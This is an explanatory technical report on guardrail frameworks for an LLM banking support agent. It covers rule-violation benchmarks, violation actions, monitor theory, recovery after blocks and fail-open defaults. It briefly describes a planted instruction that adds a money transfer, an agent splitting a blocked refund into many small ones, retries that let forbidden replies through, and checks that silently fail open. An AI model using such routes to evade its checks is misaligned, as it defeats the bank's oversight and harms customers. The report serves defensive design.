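Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The policies contain 61,699 distinct rules in total, and the model has to list every rule that a conversation breaks. The test has three levels:

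- Level 0 has about 16 rules per policy, which the model can judge independently. Some are on the conversation's topic but don't apply to what happened.
- Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules per policy. An exception can excuse a broken rule, and a condition can make an acceptable reply a violation.
- Level 2 expresses a similar structure in invented concepts and terms, with about 33 rules per policy, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of what is unsafe.

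Ten frontier models read each policy as a whole. Of the five guard models, only the two versions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard can return an arbitrary list of broken rules, so the other three judged one rule at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model's list of broken rules was exactly right.

| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Whole policy** | | | |
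| Ten frontier models, lowest to highest | 39.2–58.1 | 19.3–35.3 | 3.5–13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| **One rule at a time** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
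| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard model's Level 1 score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged rules separately, so understanding a rule was probably not its main difficulty. Judging rules separately was also easier, though, because the researchers supplied the relevant context with each rule. The bank would have to work out which exceptions affect which rules, and a 29-rule policy would need 29 calls per conversation.

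An exact match is a harsh standard when an average conversation breaks five to seven rules. A guardrail that finds five of six violations would still have grounds to block the reply, but it scores zero. Zhang and colleagues also report a disagreement rate, summed over all cases:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{\text{rules wrongly listed} + \text{rules missed}}{\text{rules in the model's list, the correct list or both}}$$

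If the correct list is rules 2, 5 and 9 and a model returns 2, 5 and 7, it has one wrong rule and one missed rule among the four that appear in either list, so its error rate is 50%. With the whole policy, GPT-5.5's error rates were 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% on the three levels. It therefore got most individual rules right at Level 0, although its complete list was wrong in nearly half of the cases.

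Many errors came from matching words without checking their meaning. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. Models also applied exceptions too readily. With the bank's rule, the equivalent mistake would be to allow the disclosure after reading "I don't have power of attorney yet."

The drop between levels may partly reflect differences in writing, because GPT-5.4 wrote the Level 0 policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Level 1 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Level 2. Language models also set the labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the sample they reviewed, but some labels may be wrong, which would lower a model's exact-match score even when its answer was right. Newer models have come out since the test and may well score higher.

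For the bank, the results favour short policies with few exceptions.

### How small a part can change

When a check finds a violation, the framework may have to withhold the whole text, or it may be able to change only a few characters. According to Microsoft, Azure's filter usually withholds an entire non-streamed reply. A customer who asked three questions could therefore lose all three answers because one sentence broke a rule.

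Guardrails AI can act on smaller parts. The company's *OnFail Actions* describes a `filter` action that omits only the field that failed, so the bank could keep a case record and drop its `reply`. This works only if the program that receives the record can handle a missing field. The company's toxic-language validator can also remove single sentences, which is risky if the offending sentence contains the refund date.

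The `fix` action can replace part of a value. In Guardrails AI's example, "damn you!" becomes "you!", which contains no swear word but isn't a useful reply. Changing a short span works better for an account number, because "your account ending in ****" still makes sense.

A framework needs a span's location to change it. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" for a reply doesn't provide that location. The bank could submit each sentence separately and remove those labeled unsafe, but the model would then classify every sentence without its context.

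The framework must also be able to put the changed text back. AISIX can mask text in a tool call's arguments but not in the tool's name. Anthropic's models sign their thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning, and editing a block would invalidate the signature. So if a client sends back a thinking block containing an account number, AISIX can detect the number with a masking rule but forwards it unchanged. On another route, AISIX can mask a readable summary of the reasoning, but an encrypted copy of the original still goes to the provider. AISIX recommends blocking where this is unacceptable, so the bank would have to reject the whole request to keep one account number from the provider.

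## What happens when content breaks a rule

A violation action is what a framework does after a check finds a broken rule, such as masking an account number or rejecting the whole request. Guardrails AI offers eight violation actions, and a developer chooses one for each validator.

### One insult and eight responses

Guardrails AI demonstrates the actions with a toy validator that rejects any text containing either of two swear words. Suppose the bank attaches this validator to the support agent's replies and the model writes "damn you!"

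| Action | What the bank's program receives | Extra model calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `exception` | An error instead of text | None |
| `reask` | A new reply, if the model writes one that passes | One per attempt, up to a limit |
| `fix` | "you!" | None |
| `fix_reask` | "you!", because the shortened text passes a second check | None here; the same as `reask` if the fixed text fails |
| `filter` | An empty response | None |
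| `refrain` | An empty response | None |
| `noop` | "damn you!" | None |
| `custom` | Whatever the developer's own function returns | Depends on the function |

For plain text, `filter` and `refrain` have the same effect. For a structured record, `filter` removes only the field that failed, while `refrain` withholds the whole output. A `custom` function receives the failed text and the reasons for the failure, so the bank could use one to send a fixed apology.

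The toy validator in the code that Guardrails AI published with the example has a bug that affects `reask`. It deletes the swear word before it composes the error message. The model would therefore receive a message that "you!" contains toxic language, which leaves it little to correct. Composing the message before deleting the word would fix the bug.

Most of these actions don't work with streaming. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, only `noop` and `exception` do, so a bank that streams its replies can log the insult or raise an error but can't repair the text. The same page recommends exceptions for complex applications because the program can then respond differently to each kind of failure.

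The default action matters most to developers who never choose one. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* gives `noop` as the default and shows the result of checking a sentence that contains a name and an e-mail address. The field `validation_passed` is false, but `validated_output` still contains the original sentence. A program that reads only `validated_output` would send the rejected sentence to the customer, an easy mistake to make given the field's name.

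This page conflicts with the company's guide to version 0.6, which announced the change to `exception` described earlier. The default probably depends on the installed version, so after an upgrade, a guard that used to do nothing could crash a program that doesn't catch the error.

### When several validators fail

Suppose a reply contains both an insult and another customer's account number. The bank has set its toxicity validator to `reask` and its personal-data validator to `fix`. Guardrails AI's description of its validation loop, written for versions 0.4 and 0.5, gives this order for validators that run concurrently on the same text:

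1. `exception` takes effect as soon as a validator with that setting fails.
2. `filter` or `refrain` comes next, and the guard returns whichever finishes first.
3. `reask` follows, with all the complaints merged into one request.
4. `fix` comes last, with all the corrected versions merged.

`noop` doesn't need a place in the order because it changes nothing. `fix_reask` counts as `fix` if the corrected text passes and as `reask` if it fails. A `custom` function counts as whichever action its return value resembles.

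In the bank's case `reask` outranks `fix`, so the guard requests a new reply instead of masking the number in the old one. If the bank added a third validator set to `filter` and it also failed, the customer would get an empty reply and the model would not get a second attempt. Merging fixes could also go wrong if two validators change the same words, since each starts from the original text.

A synchronous run instead applies actions in the order the developer listed the validators. The ordinary `Guard` class switches to synchronous validation if it can't use Python's event loop, the mechanism that runs tasks concurrently. The sample output in *Use on_fail actions* includes a warning about this switch. The same guard could therefore respond differently in a test and in production, which is a good reason to test replies that break two rules at once.

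### Responses in other frameworks

| Product and event | Usual response | What stays in the conversation history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeMo Guardrails, self-check on input | A refusal message, then no further processing | The refusal, if the application stores replies as they arrive |
| OpenAI Guardrails, input or output | An exception | Nothing, if the application stores messages only after they pass |
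| OpenAI's `GuardrailAgent`, tool call | Rejects the call, and the agent continues | A rejection that the agent can explain to the user |
| AISIX, input | An error with status 422 | The client's own copy of the message |
| Pydantic, input | A refusal message, with no model call | The original prompt |
| Pydantic, tool call | A refusal in place of the tool's result | The requested call and the refusal |

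NeMo's input rails can reject a message or alter it, for example by masking or rephrasing, according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*. In NVIDIA's published self-check flow, a failed check triggers `bot refuse to respond` and then `stop`. The customer receives the refusal as an ordinary sentence, so a program that checks only for errors could count the blocked request as a success.

By default, the OpenAI Guardrails client raises `GuardrailTripwireTriggered` when content breaks a rule, which makes the violation harder to overlook. OpenAI's *Tripwires* shows how to turn this off with `suppress_tripwire=True`. With that setting, the application receives the response along with the check results and has to look for violations itself.

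`GuardrailAgent` is less strict with tool calls. If the customer asks for her balance and a planted instruction adds a transfer, by default it rejects the transfer and lets the agent answer the question. With `block_on_tool_violations=True`, it stops the whole run instead. The default seems reasonable for a mistaken call, but it lets an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions keep trying other tools.

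OpenAI warns developers not to add a customer's message to the conversation history before it passes the guardrail checks. Otherwise, blocked text goes to the model with every later request.

In Pydantic's harness, a blocked message can leave sensitive data in the history. Input guards can run in a chain, such as a masking guard followed by a keyword check. If the keyword check blocks a message containing a card number, the chain ends before Pydantic writes the masked version to the history, so the unmasked number stays there. Putting the masking guard last avoids this, but the earlier guards then read the unmasked number.

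A tool guard can also replace a call's arguments. If a guard reduced a £5,000 refund to £100, the tool would pay £100, but the history would still show the model's request for £5,000. Unless the tool's result clearly stated the amount, the agent could tell the customer to expect £5,000.

The harness can also hold a tool call for a person to approve. Suppose the bank wants an employee to review refunds above £50, and the agent requests one for £80. The guard returns `approve`, and the run ends with a list of pending calls. The employee can approve the call, change its arguments or deny it. The application then resumes the run from its saved history, and the model receives any denial as the tool's result.

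The guard runs again when execution resumes. It no longer requests approval for that call, but it can still block the call. If the bank has lowered its refund limit to £60 in the meantime, the £80 refund fails even though the employee approved it.

A Pydantic guard should return true, false or one of the harness's result objects. If a developer instead returns a classifier's label, such as the text "unsafe", the content gets through because Python treats any non-empty text as true. The current version only warns about this, but Pydantic plans to raise an error in a future release.

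### Monitor mode

AISIX blocks by default, but an administrator can switch a guardrail to monitor mode, which records what the guardrail would have done without doing it. As *Guardrail Behavior* explains, each match adds a `would_block` or `would_mask` entry to the request's usage record, with the guardrail's name and the point where it matched. Content that the guardrail would have masked reaches the model or the customer unchanged.

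Monitor mode can reveal false positives without withholding answers from users. If the bank ran its prompt-injection check this way on the 1,000 labelled messages, 59 entries would appear. The count is harder to interpret in long conversations, because a client that resends the whole history can produce a new entry for the same message with every request. Some `would_block` entries record a check that couldn't finish, and these carry a failure tag.

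Because monitor mode lets requests through, its records can't show how an agent would behave after a block. A bank's agent whose £5,000 refund is blocked might apologise, ask an employee or split the payment into fifty refunds of £100. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that once blocking changes an agent's later requests, data from runs without blocking may not be enough to determine the trade-off between safety and lost work.

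### Rules that a blocking guardrail can enforce

A £100 limit on each refund would allow all of the fifty small refunds, so the bank needs a limit on the total. A guardrail that blocks single calls can enforce that limit if it keeps a running sum, but there are other rules that no guardrail of this kind can enforce.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's actions one by one and halt the program just before a forbidden action. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing that follows can undo it. If $\sigma$ is a sequence of actions and $\sigma_{1..i}$ is its first $i$ actions, then:

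$$\sigma \text{ breaks the rule} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i,\ \text{every continuation of } \sigma_{1..i} \text{ breaks the rule}$$

"No refund above £100" meets this definition, because a £5,000 refund breaks the rule whatever the agent does next. So does "no more than £100 to one customer in a day". Ray uses a similar daily cap as an example and shows that a gate can enforce it with one counter per recipient per day.

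The rule "every refund is followed by a log entry" isn't a safety property. After an unlogged refund, the agent could still write the entry, so the rule is never definitively broken. Halting the agent after the refund would only ensure that the entry is never written.

The bank could adopt a stricter rule requiring the next action after a refund to be a log entry. Schneider gives a close equivalent, in which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except provide the service. That is a safety property, but a seller who takes the payment and then does nothing also satisfies it. With a five-second deadline, the rule is technically a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

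Schneider also considered a monitor that notifies the program of a violation and lets it try something else, and concluded that this adds no new enforceable rules. Ray reaches the same conclusion about a gate that can replace one action with another. Feedback and rewriting may save more of the customer's task, but they don't let a guardrail enforce more kinds of rule.

### Holding back a refund until its log entry

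Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), gave the monitor two further powers. It can suppress an action, which means keeping it from taking effect, and it can insert actions of its own. They call this monitor an edit automaton. It can enforce the logging rule by pretending to carry out a refund and releasing it later:

| The agent requests | The monitor's response | What has really happened |
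| --- | --- | --- |
| A £12 refund | Holds it, and tells the agent it succeeded | Nothing |
| A log entry | Releases the refund, then the entry | The refund and the entry |

If the agent crashes after requesting the refund, no money has moved and the rule still holds. The monitor is sound because the actions it releases always obey the rule. It is also transparent because it doesn't change the sequence of actions of an agent that already obeys the rule.

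Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order. The logging rule qualifies if one entry can cover all earlier refunds, but it may not if each refund needs its own entry. Suppose the agent starts refund 2 before it logs refund 1, starts refund 3 before it logs refund 2, and so on forever. Every refund eventually gets its entry, but at least one is always unlogged, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could safely release anything.

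The bigger practical problem is pretending to the agent that a withheld payment has gone through. If the log entry has to include a confirmation number from the payment server, the agent can't write it until the payment has really happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a program that needs a reply to an e-mail. Ray therefore models agent guardrails as gates that decide whether to allow an irreversible action before it happens. He uses almost the same rule, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, to show that such gates are weaker than edit automata.

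The bank could have the harness write the log entry as soon as a refund goes through, in case the agent forgets, but a crash between the two steps would still leave the refund unlogged. A better solution is to reverse the order and allow a refund only if the log already contains an entry for it. That is a safety property, so an ordinary blocking guardrail can enforce it. The worst outcome is a log entry for a refund that never happened, which an employee can correct.

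These results all assume that the monitor recognises each action correctly. That is reasonable when it has to recognise a tool's name or an amount, but much less so when it has to recognise an insult.

### Whether agents recover after a block

A blocked agent may fail at its task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail tasks. It reports that enforcement stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero on complex retail ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this the most significant empirical finding on enforcement, which seems too strong for a result from two small models.

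*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail that explains why it rejected a tool call. The benchmark has 580 scenarios with simulated tools, in areas such as e-mail and customer service. Before each tool call, three checks run at once. One validates the arguments, another looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any check fails, the agent receives the combined feedback and can try again. After two unsuccessful retries, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

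The detailed results cover Claude Opus 4.5 running in LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents:

| Scenarios | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originally failed | 151 | 30 now pass, 121 still fail |
| Originally passed | 429 | 427 still pass, 2 now fail |

The guardrail turned 19.9% of the failures into successes and 0.5% of the successes into failures, for a net gain of 28 scenarios, or about 5 percentage points. Across six models, it raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt was less effective than the guardrail for every model, and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

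Four in five failures remained, possibly in part because of where the checks run. Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures in LlamaIndex involved a missing tool call. An agent that skips its last tool and answers directly makes no further call to trigger the checks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the scenarios, ran the checks and judged the results, so the guardrail may share the judge's preferences. The judge agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases, which supports its scores but doesn't rule out shared preferences. The experiment also didn't test blocking without feedback, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation.

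*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against formal rules. The paper found that a model corrected a denied call more often when the denial explained which obligation the call had failed to meet, though this feedback didn't significantly change overall task success. The system can also compute a corrected call and prove that it is allowed, but the researchers tested this only on recorded denials, without giving the corrected calls to an agent.

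Two other studies point the same way. In *ToolSafe* (2026), stopping the agent when an attack was detected noticeably reduced the share of legitimate tasks it completed, while giving it feedback improved both safety and task completion. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of coding agents, human reviewers counted 129 runs with safety gains, 100 of which preserved all the legitimate work. Legitimate work was lost in 55 runs, including the other 29 with safety gains. Because of these losses, the researchers call continuing safely after a block the main remaining challenge.

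Blocking can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks on tool arguments and database state that raised task success by preventing changes the agent couldn't undo. If the support agent tries to close the wrong account, simply refusing the call gives it a chance to close the right one.

### When refusing is unsafe

Blocking a refund usually leaves the customer no worse off than before, but blocking an urgent action can harm them. For example, if a customer reports a stolen card and a guardrail refuses the request to freeze it, the thief can keep spending.

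Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, studied this problem with a guardrail called ReGuard, which replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. They trained a small language model in simulators to estimate how close a situation will come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid it:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the guardrail's information about the situation, $\pi$ is a way of acting from now on, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$, which becomes negative when failure occurs. If $V(z)$ is negative, no way of acting can avoid failure. ReGuard scores each proposed action in the same way, allows it if the score is positive, and otherwise replaces it with an action of its own.

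When ReGuard chose every action in a driving simulator, 77.3% of runs reached the goal safely and 18.8% ended in a collision or off the road. A version with perfect information about the simulated world succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%.

The team then used ReGuard to supervise other models and compared it with a guard built like Llama Guard, which could only stop the car. The stop-only guard had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unsupervised models. The simulation ended whenever the guard intervened, so a car speeding towards an obstacle counted as safely stopped, although on a real road it would still need to brake or steer.

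Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only guard barely helped. That guard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened too late to steer away. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, which let it intervene earlier. It was still overconfident, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy couldn't save the car.

The other tests are weaker evidence. In a shopping simulation, ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting points, but GPT-4o did equally well without special training. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver and cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, but the researchers gave it the correct steering action, so it only had to put the advice into words.

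ReGuard also needs a simulator that produces reliable outcomes, and its safety goal is fixed during training. A bank would struggle to simulate every consequence of a refund. For the stolen card, the bank could write the safe alternative by hand, such as a temporary freeze that an employee reviews later.

### The costs of retrying and rewriting

Each retry costs at least one more model call. If a retry passes with probability $p$, independently of earlier ones, and the framework allows $n$ retries, then:

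$$\text{share still failing} = (1-p)^n \qquad \text{average extra calls} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

If each retry passes with probability $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the failed replies still fail after two retries, with an average of 1.5 extra calls per failed reply. With $p = 0.1$, 81% still fail, with an average of 1.9 extra calls. Checks add more calls. In Naik and colleagues' design, a tool call that never passes goes through nine guard calls and two more attempts by the agent before a person is notified.

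Retries also give bad content more chances to get through. The bank's prompt-injection check catches 80% of attacks. If an output check had the same recall and the model kept producing forbidden replies, the chance of at least one passing in three attempts would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single attempt. This assumes that the check's errors are independent, which is probably wrong. However, feedback explaining why a reply was rejected could make evasion even easier.

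Rewriting avoids the extra calls but can change the meaning. Pydantic's personal-data detector treats `git@github.com` as an e-mail address, so masking it breaks a working command for downloading code. Asking the model to rewrite its own text can cause similar problems. In Guardrails AI's `reask` example, a user asks for an invented name and e-mail address, and the final reply contains the placeholders `<PERSON>` and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`, which avoid personal data but don't answer the request.

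A retry limit prevents most endless loops. Guardrails AI has `num_reasks`, and Pydantic counts output retries toward the run's limit. However, a developer using Temporal, a system that restarts interrupted programs, can bypass that limit by accident. If a Pydantic guard raises the developer's own exception type to report a violation, Temporal treats the step as failed and, by default, repeats it without limit. Raising the harness's `OutputBlocked` avoids this, but raising a subclass of it does not.

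## What happens when the check itself fails

A guardrail framework responds to a violation based on a check's verdict. If the bank's prompt-injection detector is down when a customer asks about her second £12 fee, it returns no verdict, and the framework's failure setting determines whether her message reaches the model. If nobody at the bank has chosen that setting, the vendor's default applies.

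### Six kinds of execution failure

| Failure | Example at the bank |
| --- | --- |
| Unreachable service | The network link to the detector is down |
| Timeout | The detector needs 20 seconds, but the framework waits only 12 |
| Internal error | The detector's model crashes while its web server keeps answering |
| Bad configuration | The path to a checking script contains a typing error |
| Malformed verdict | The detector returns a risk score of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
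| Oversized or unreadable content | The conversation is longer than the detector accepts |

A single product may treat these failures differently. Google Cloud says its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform processes a request without Model Armor's screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region handling the request. But the request fails if the bank's template, which holds its filter settings, doesn't exist in that region. A region without Model Armor presumably has no template either, so the two rules seem to conflict there, and the bank would have to test which one takes effect.

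Configuration errors should be handled more strictly than outages, because an outage usually ends on its own, while a wrong setting could leave every request unchecked until somebody notices. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes an integration that follows this rule. An administrator can let requests continue when Palo Alto Networks' detection service is unavailable, but configuration errors always block them.

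Malformed verdicts are easy to mishandle. Gray Swan's Cygnal service gives each message a violation score between 0 and 1. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway treats the check as failed if the score is missing, outside that range, sent as text or NaN ("not a number"). In most programming languages, testing whether NaN is at least 0.5 returns "false", so without this rule a program could treat a message with a broken score as clean.

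Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach hooks, which are programs or other handlers that run at set moments, such as before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that a hook can block a call by exiting with code 2. Code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, normally lets the call continue unless the hook also prints a valid decision. A Python script that crashes exits with code 1, so the call it was meant to check would go ahead. A mistyped path, invalid output or a timeout has the same effect. Command hooks time out after ten minutes by default, so a stalled hook can hold up the agent for that long before the call goes ahead.

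A call that continues this way still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `block` on hooks that run a command or call a web address. A few events are stricter by default. For example, if a hook that runs before a requested model change times out, Claude Code blocks the change.

### Documented defaults

Some of the largest vendors favour availability. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure completes the request unfiltered if the content filter is down or too slow. Mend's library, which has settings much like those of OpenAI Guardrails, also continues by default when a check fails.

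LiteLLM's default when a check fails depends on the integration. Its *Generic Guardrail API*, a beta feature that lets a vendor connect a detector through one web endpoint, blocks the request if that endpoint is unreachable. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and its page on XecGuard, the integrations with those two detection services also block the request. The Gray Swan integration lets it continue.

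In the table, a dash means that the vendor's page on the default gives no setting to change it.

| Product and date of documentation | Default after an execution failure | Setting for the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure content filter, April 2026 | Continues, with an error field in the response | – |
| Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, October 2026 | Continues in the cases above | – |
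| OpenAI Guardrails, February 2026 | Continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Mend, May 2026 | Continues, with the result marked `execution_failed` | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Claude Code hooks before a tool call, November 2026 | Continues to the permission rules | `onFailure: "block"` |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan, December 2026 | Continues | `fail_open: false` |
| LiteLLM generic interface, July 2026 | Blocks if the endpoint is unreachable | `unreachable_fallback: fail_open` |
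| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS, May 2026 | Blocks | `fallback_on_error: allow` |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard, June 2026 | Blocks if the service is unreachable | `unreachable_fallback: fail_open` |
| LiteLLM with XecGuard, July 2026 | Blocks | `block_on_error: false` |
| AISIX, November 2026 | Blocks | `fail_open: true` |

The five LiteLLM rows use four different setting names, and `false` makes one integration stricter and another more lenient. An administrator who reuses a value from one integration in another could easily get the opposite of the behavior they intended.

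Defaults also change between versions. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let requests through by default when a check failed, so a configuration file that never mentions `fail_open` may start blocking requests during outages after an upgrade. Older gateways also ignored `fail_open` on AISIX's built-in keyword and personal-data checks because those checks don't call an outside service. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that after an upgrade, a forgotten `fail_open: true` on these checks takes effect and lets through content that AISIX can't read.

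When a check in NeMo Guardrails or Bedrock Guardrails fails, whether the message goes through can depend on the software that called it. If an application uses NeMo's checks endpoint, that application's code determines what happens. Red Hat's edition can return `error`, and an application that stops only on `blocked` would let that message through. When AISIX calls Bedrock, AISIX's settings apply, and by default they block the request if Bedrock is down.

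AISIX has separate input and output settings for what happens when a check that uses an outside service fails. Suppose a bank sets `fail_open: true` on a Bedrock guardrail that covers both sides, and Bedrock goes down. A customer's question reaches the model unchecked, and the model writes an answer. AISIX then withholds the answer because `output_fail_open` is still false, so the bank pays for an answer the customer never sees.

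### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

OpenAI Guardrails runs in "Fail-Safe Mode" by default. If a guardrail can't run in this mode, for instance because its configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the library reports that the guardrail wasn't triggered and continues. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error.

Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" to mean nearly the opposite. Their principle of fail-safe defaults requires a system to refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. They argued that a mistake in such a system tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a system that permits access by default may go unnoticed.

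Both uses have a history. An electric door lock is fail-safe if it unlocks when the power fails, so that people can escape a fire, and fail-secure if it stays locked. OpenAI uses the names in the same way, except that the purpose of failing safe is to keep the service running rather than to let people escape.

This could cause trouble in a contract or an audit. If the bank's security team requires every guardrail to be "fail-safe", a developer could satisfy the wording with OpenAI's default while doing the opposite of what the team intended. A requirement such as "if the check returns no valid verdict, the refund tool does not run" avoids the problem.

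### Fiddler behind LiteLLM

When one product calls another, each may have its own failure setting. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes a service that connects through LiteLLM's generic interface and detects personal data and secrets such as passwords. LiteLLM sends the text to Fiddler, which returns `NONE`, `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` (with a redacted version) or `BLOCKED`.

| What goes wrong | What LiteLLM receives | Setting that applies | Default result |
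| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The link to Fiddler breaks | An error or no answer | LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` | Blocked |
| A detector inside Fiddler crashes or misses the 12-second deadline | A successful response with `NONE` | Fiddler's `failure_mode` | Continues unchecked |
| Message text runs past 50,000 characters | The result for the earlier text | Fiddler's `failure_mode` | The rest continues unchecked |
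| Tool-call arguments run past 50,000 characters | `BLOCKED` | None | Blocked |

Suppose the bank leaves both settings at their defaults and a customer types her full card number. If the network fails, LiteLLM blocks the message. If the network works but Fiddler's detector crashes, LiteLLM receives `NONE`, the same answer as for a message without personal data, and forwards the card number to the model. LiteLLM's strict setting has no effect in this case because LiteLLM doesn't detect a failure.

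Fiddler joins the messages in a conversation together until it reaches the length limit. If it joins them from oldest to newest, the newest text in a long conversation would go unchecked, including whatever the customer has just typed.

Fiddler keeps the lenient default for backward compatibility and recommends `failure_mode: closed` where security matters. Its sample configuration includes that line, so a developer who copies the sample is better protected than one who leaves the line out.

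With both settings closed, Fiddler's claim that "no request can bypass scanning" is reasonable only for ordinary text that LiteLLM sends to Fiddler. The same documentation says that Fiddler doesn't scan images and may never receive tool results. Requests that don't name the guardrail also skip it if an administrator turns off `default_on`.

A similar problem can occur inside one program. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines the code around model calls in agent software, including an optional policy enforcer in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The enforcer has a model compare each proposed tool call with a security policy and answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the enforcer returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the enforcer raised an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead.

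Five of the enforcer's six return paths allow the call. Fail-open handling also accounts for 44% of what the study calls conflicting verdicts, so Gemini CLI isn't an isolated case. In either design, a strict outer setting works only if every layer inside it reports its failures as failures.

### Refusals that ignore AISIX's setting

In AISIX, `fail_open: true` doesn't guarantee that a request will continue. The gateway refuses some content regardless, mostly when it is already holding back a streamed reply for checking:

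- The held-back stream contains nothing that AISIX can read.
- The reply outgrows the buffer, unless a separate setting, `on_buffer_exceeded`, allows its release.
- AISIX has masked an account number but can't put the masked text back into the reply.

The reasoning is that AISIX would otherwise release text it had held back because the text was unchecked. In the third case, it would release text in which it had already detected an account number.

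Monitor mode has a similar exception. If an outside detector is down, a guardrail in monitor mode records the failure and lets the request continue. But if AISIX can't read the request, it can refuse the request even when every guardrail is in monitor mode, unless the guardrails that read requests have `fail_open` set to true. A bank that started a trial in monitor mode to avoid disturbing customers could therefore still block a few of their requests.

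When a provider's response to a batch job contains bytes that the AISIX gateway can't decode, the gateway checks what it can and passes on the rest unchecked, even if the guardrail is set to fail closed.

### What an outage costs under each policy

Suppose the bank's agent runs five checks on every request, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of requests that miss at least one check is:

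$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.00499$$

In about 4,990 requests in a million, at least one check fails. If every check fails open, those requests go ahead without the failed checks. If every check fails closed, the agent stops all of them, about five times as many as it would with a single check.

To compare the costs, let $q$ be the share of rule-breaking requests among those whose check fails. Let $H$ be the average harm when such a request goes through, and $D$ the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Each failed check costs $qH$ on average under fail-open and $(1-q)D$ under fail-closed, so failing closed is cheaper when:

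$$\frac{H}{D} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

This formula omits the check's recall because a check that isn't running catches nothing. It also omits the check's failure rate, since more failures increase the expected losses under both policies by the same factor.

In the bank's labelled sample, 5% of messages were attacks. At that rate, failing closed is cheaper if an attack that gets through costs more than 19 times as much as turning away a customer. If turning away a customer costs £2 in extra phone calls (an invented figure), the break-even cost of an attack is £38. If only 5 messages in 1,000 are attacks, the break-even cost rises to £398.

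$H$ is an average that includes attacks the model refuses. If the model refuses seven in ten and those do no harm, a successful attack would have to cost about £1,330 to justify failing closed at the lower attack rate. An insult probably costs less, while a leak of other customers' account data could cost far more. The bank could sensibly choose different policies for different checks.

#### When failures are connected

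Checks often share a cloud service, a network or a configuration file, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose five checks each fail on one request in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about 4,990 requests in a million miss at least one check, and about one in a million billion misses all five. If all five checks use one service and fail only when it does, 1,000 requests in a million are affected, but each of them misses all five checks.

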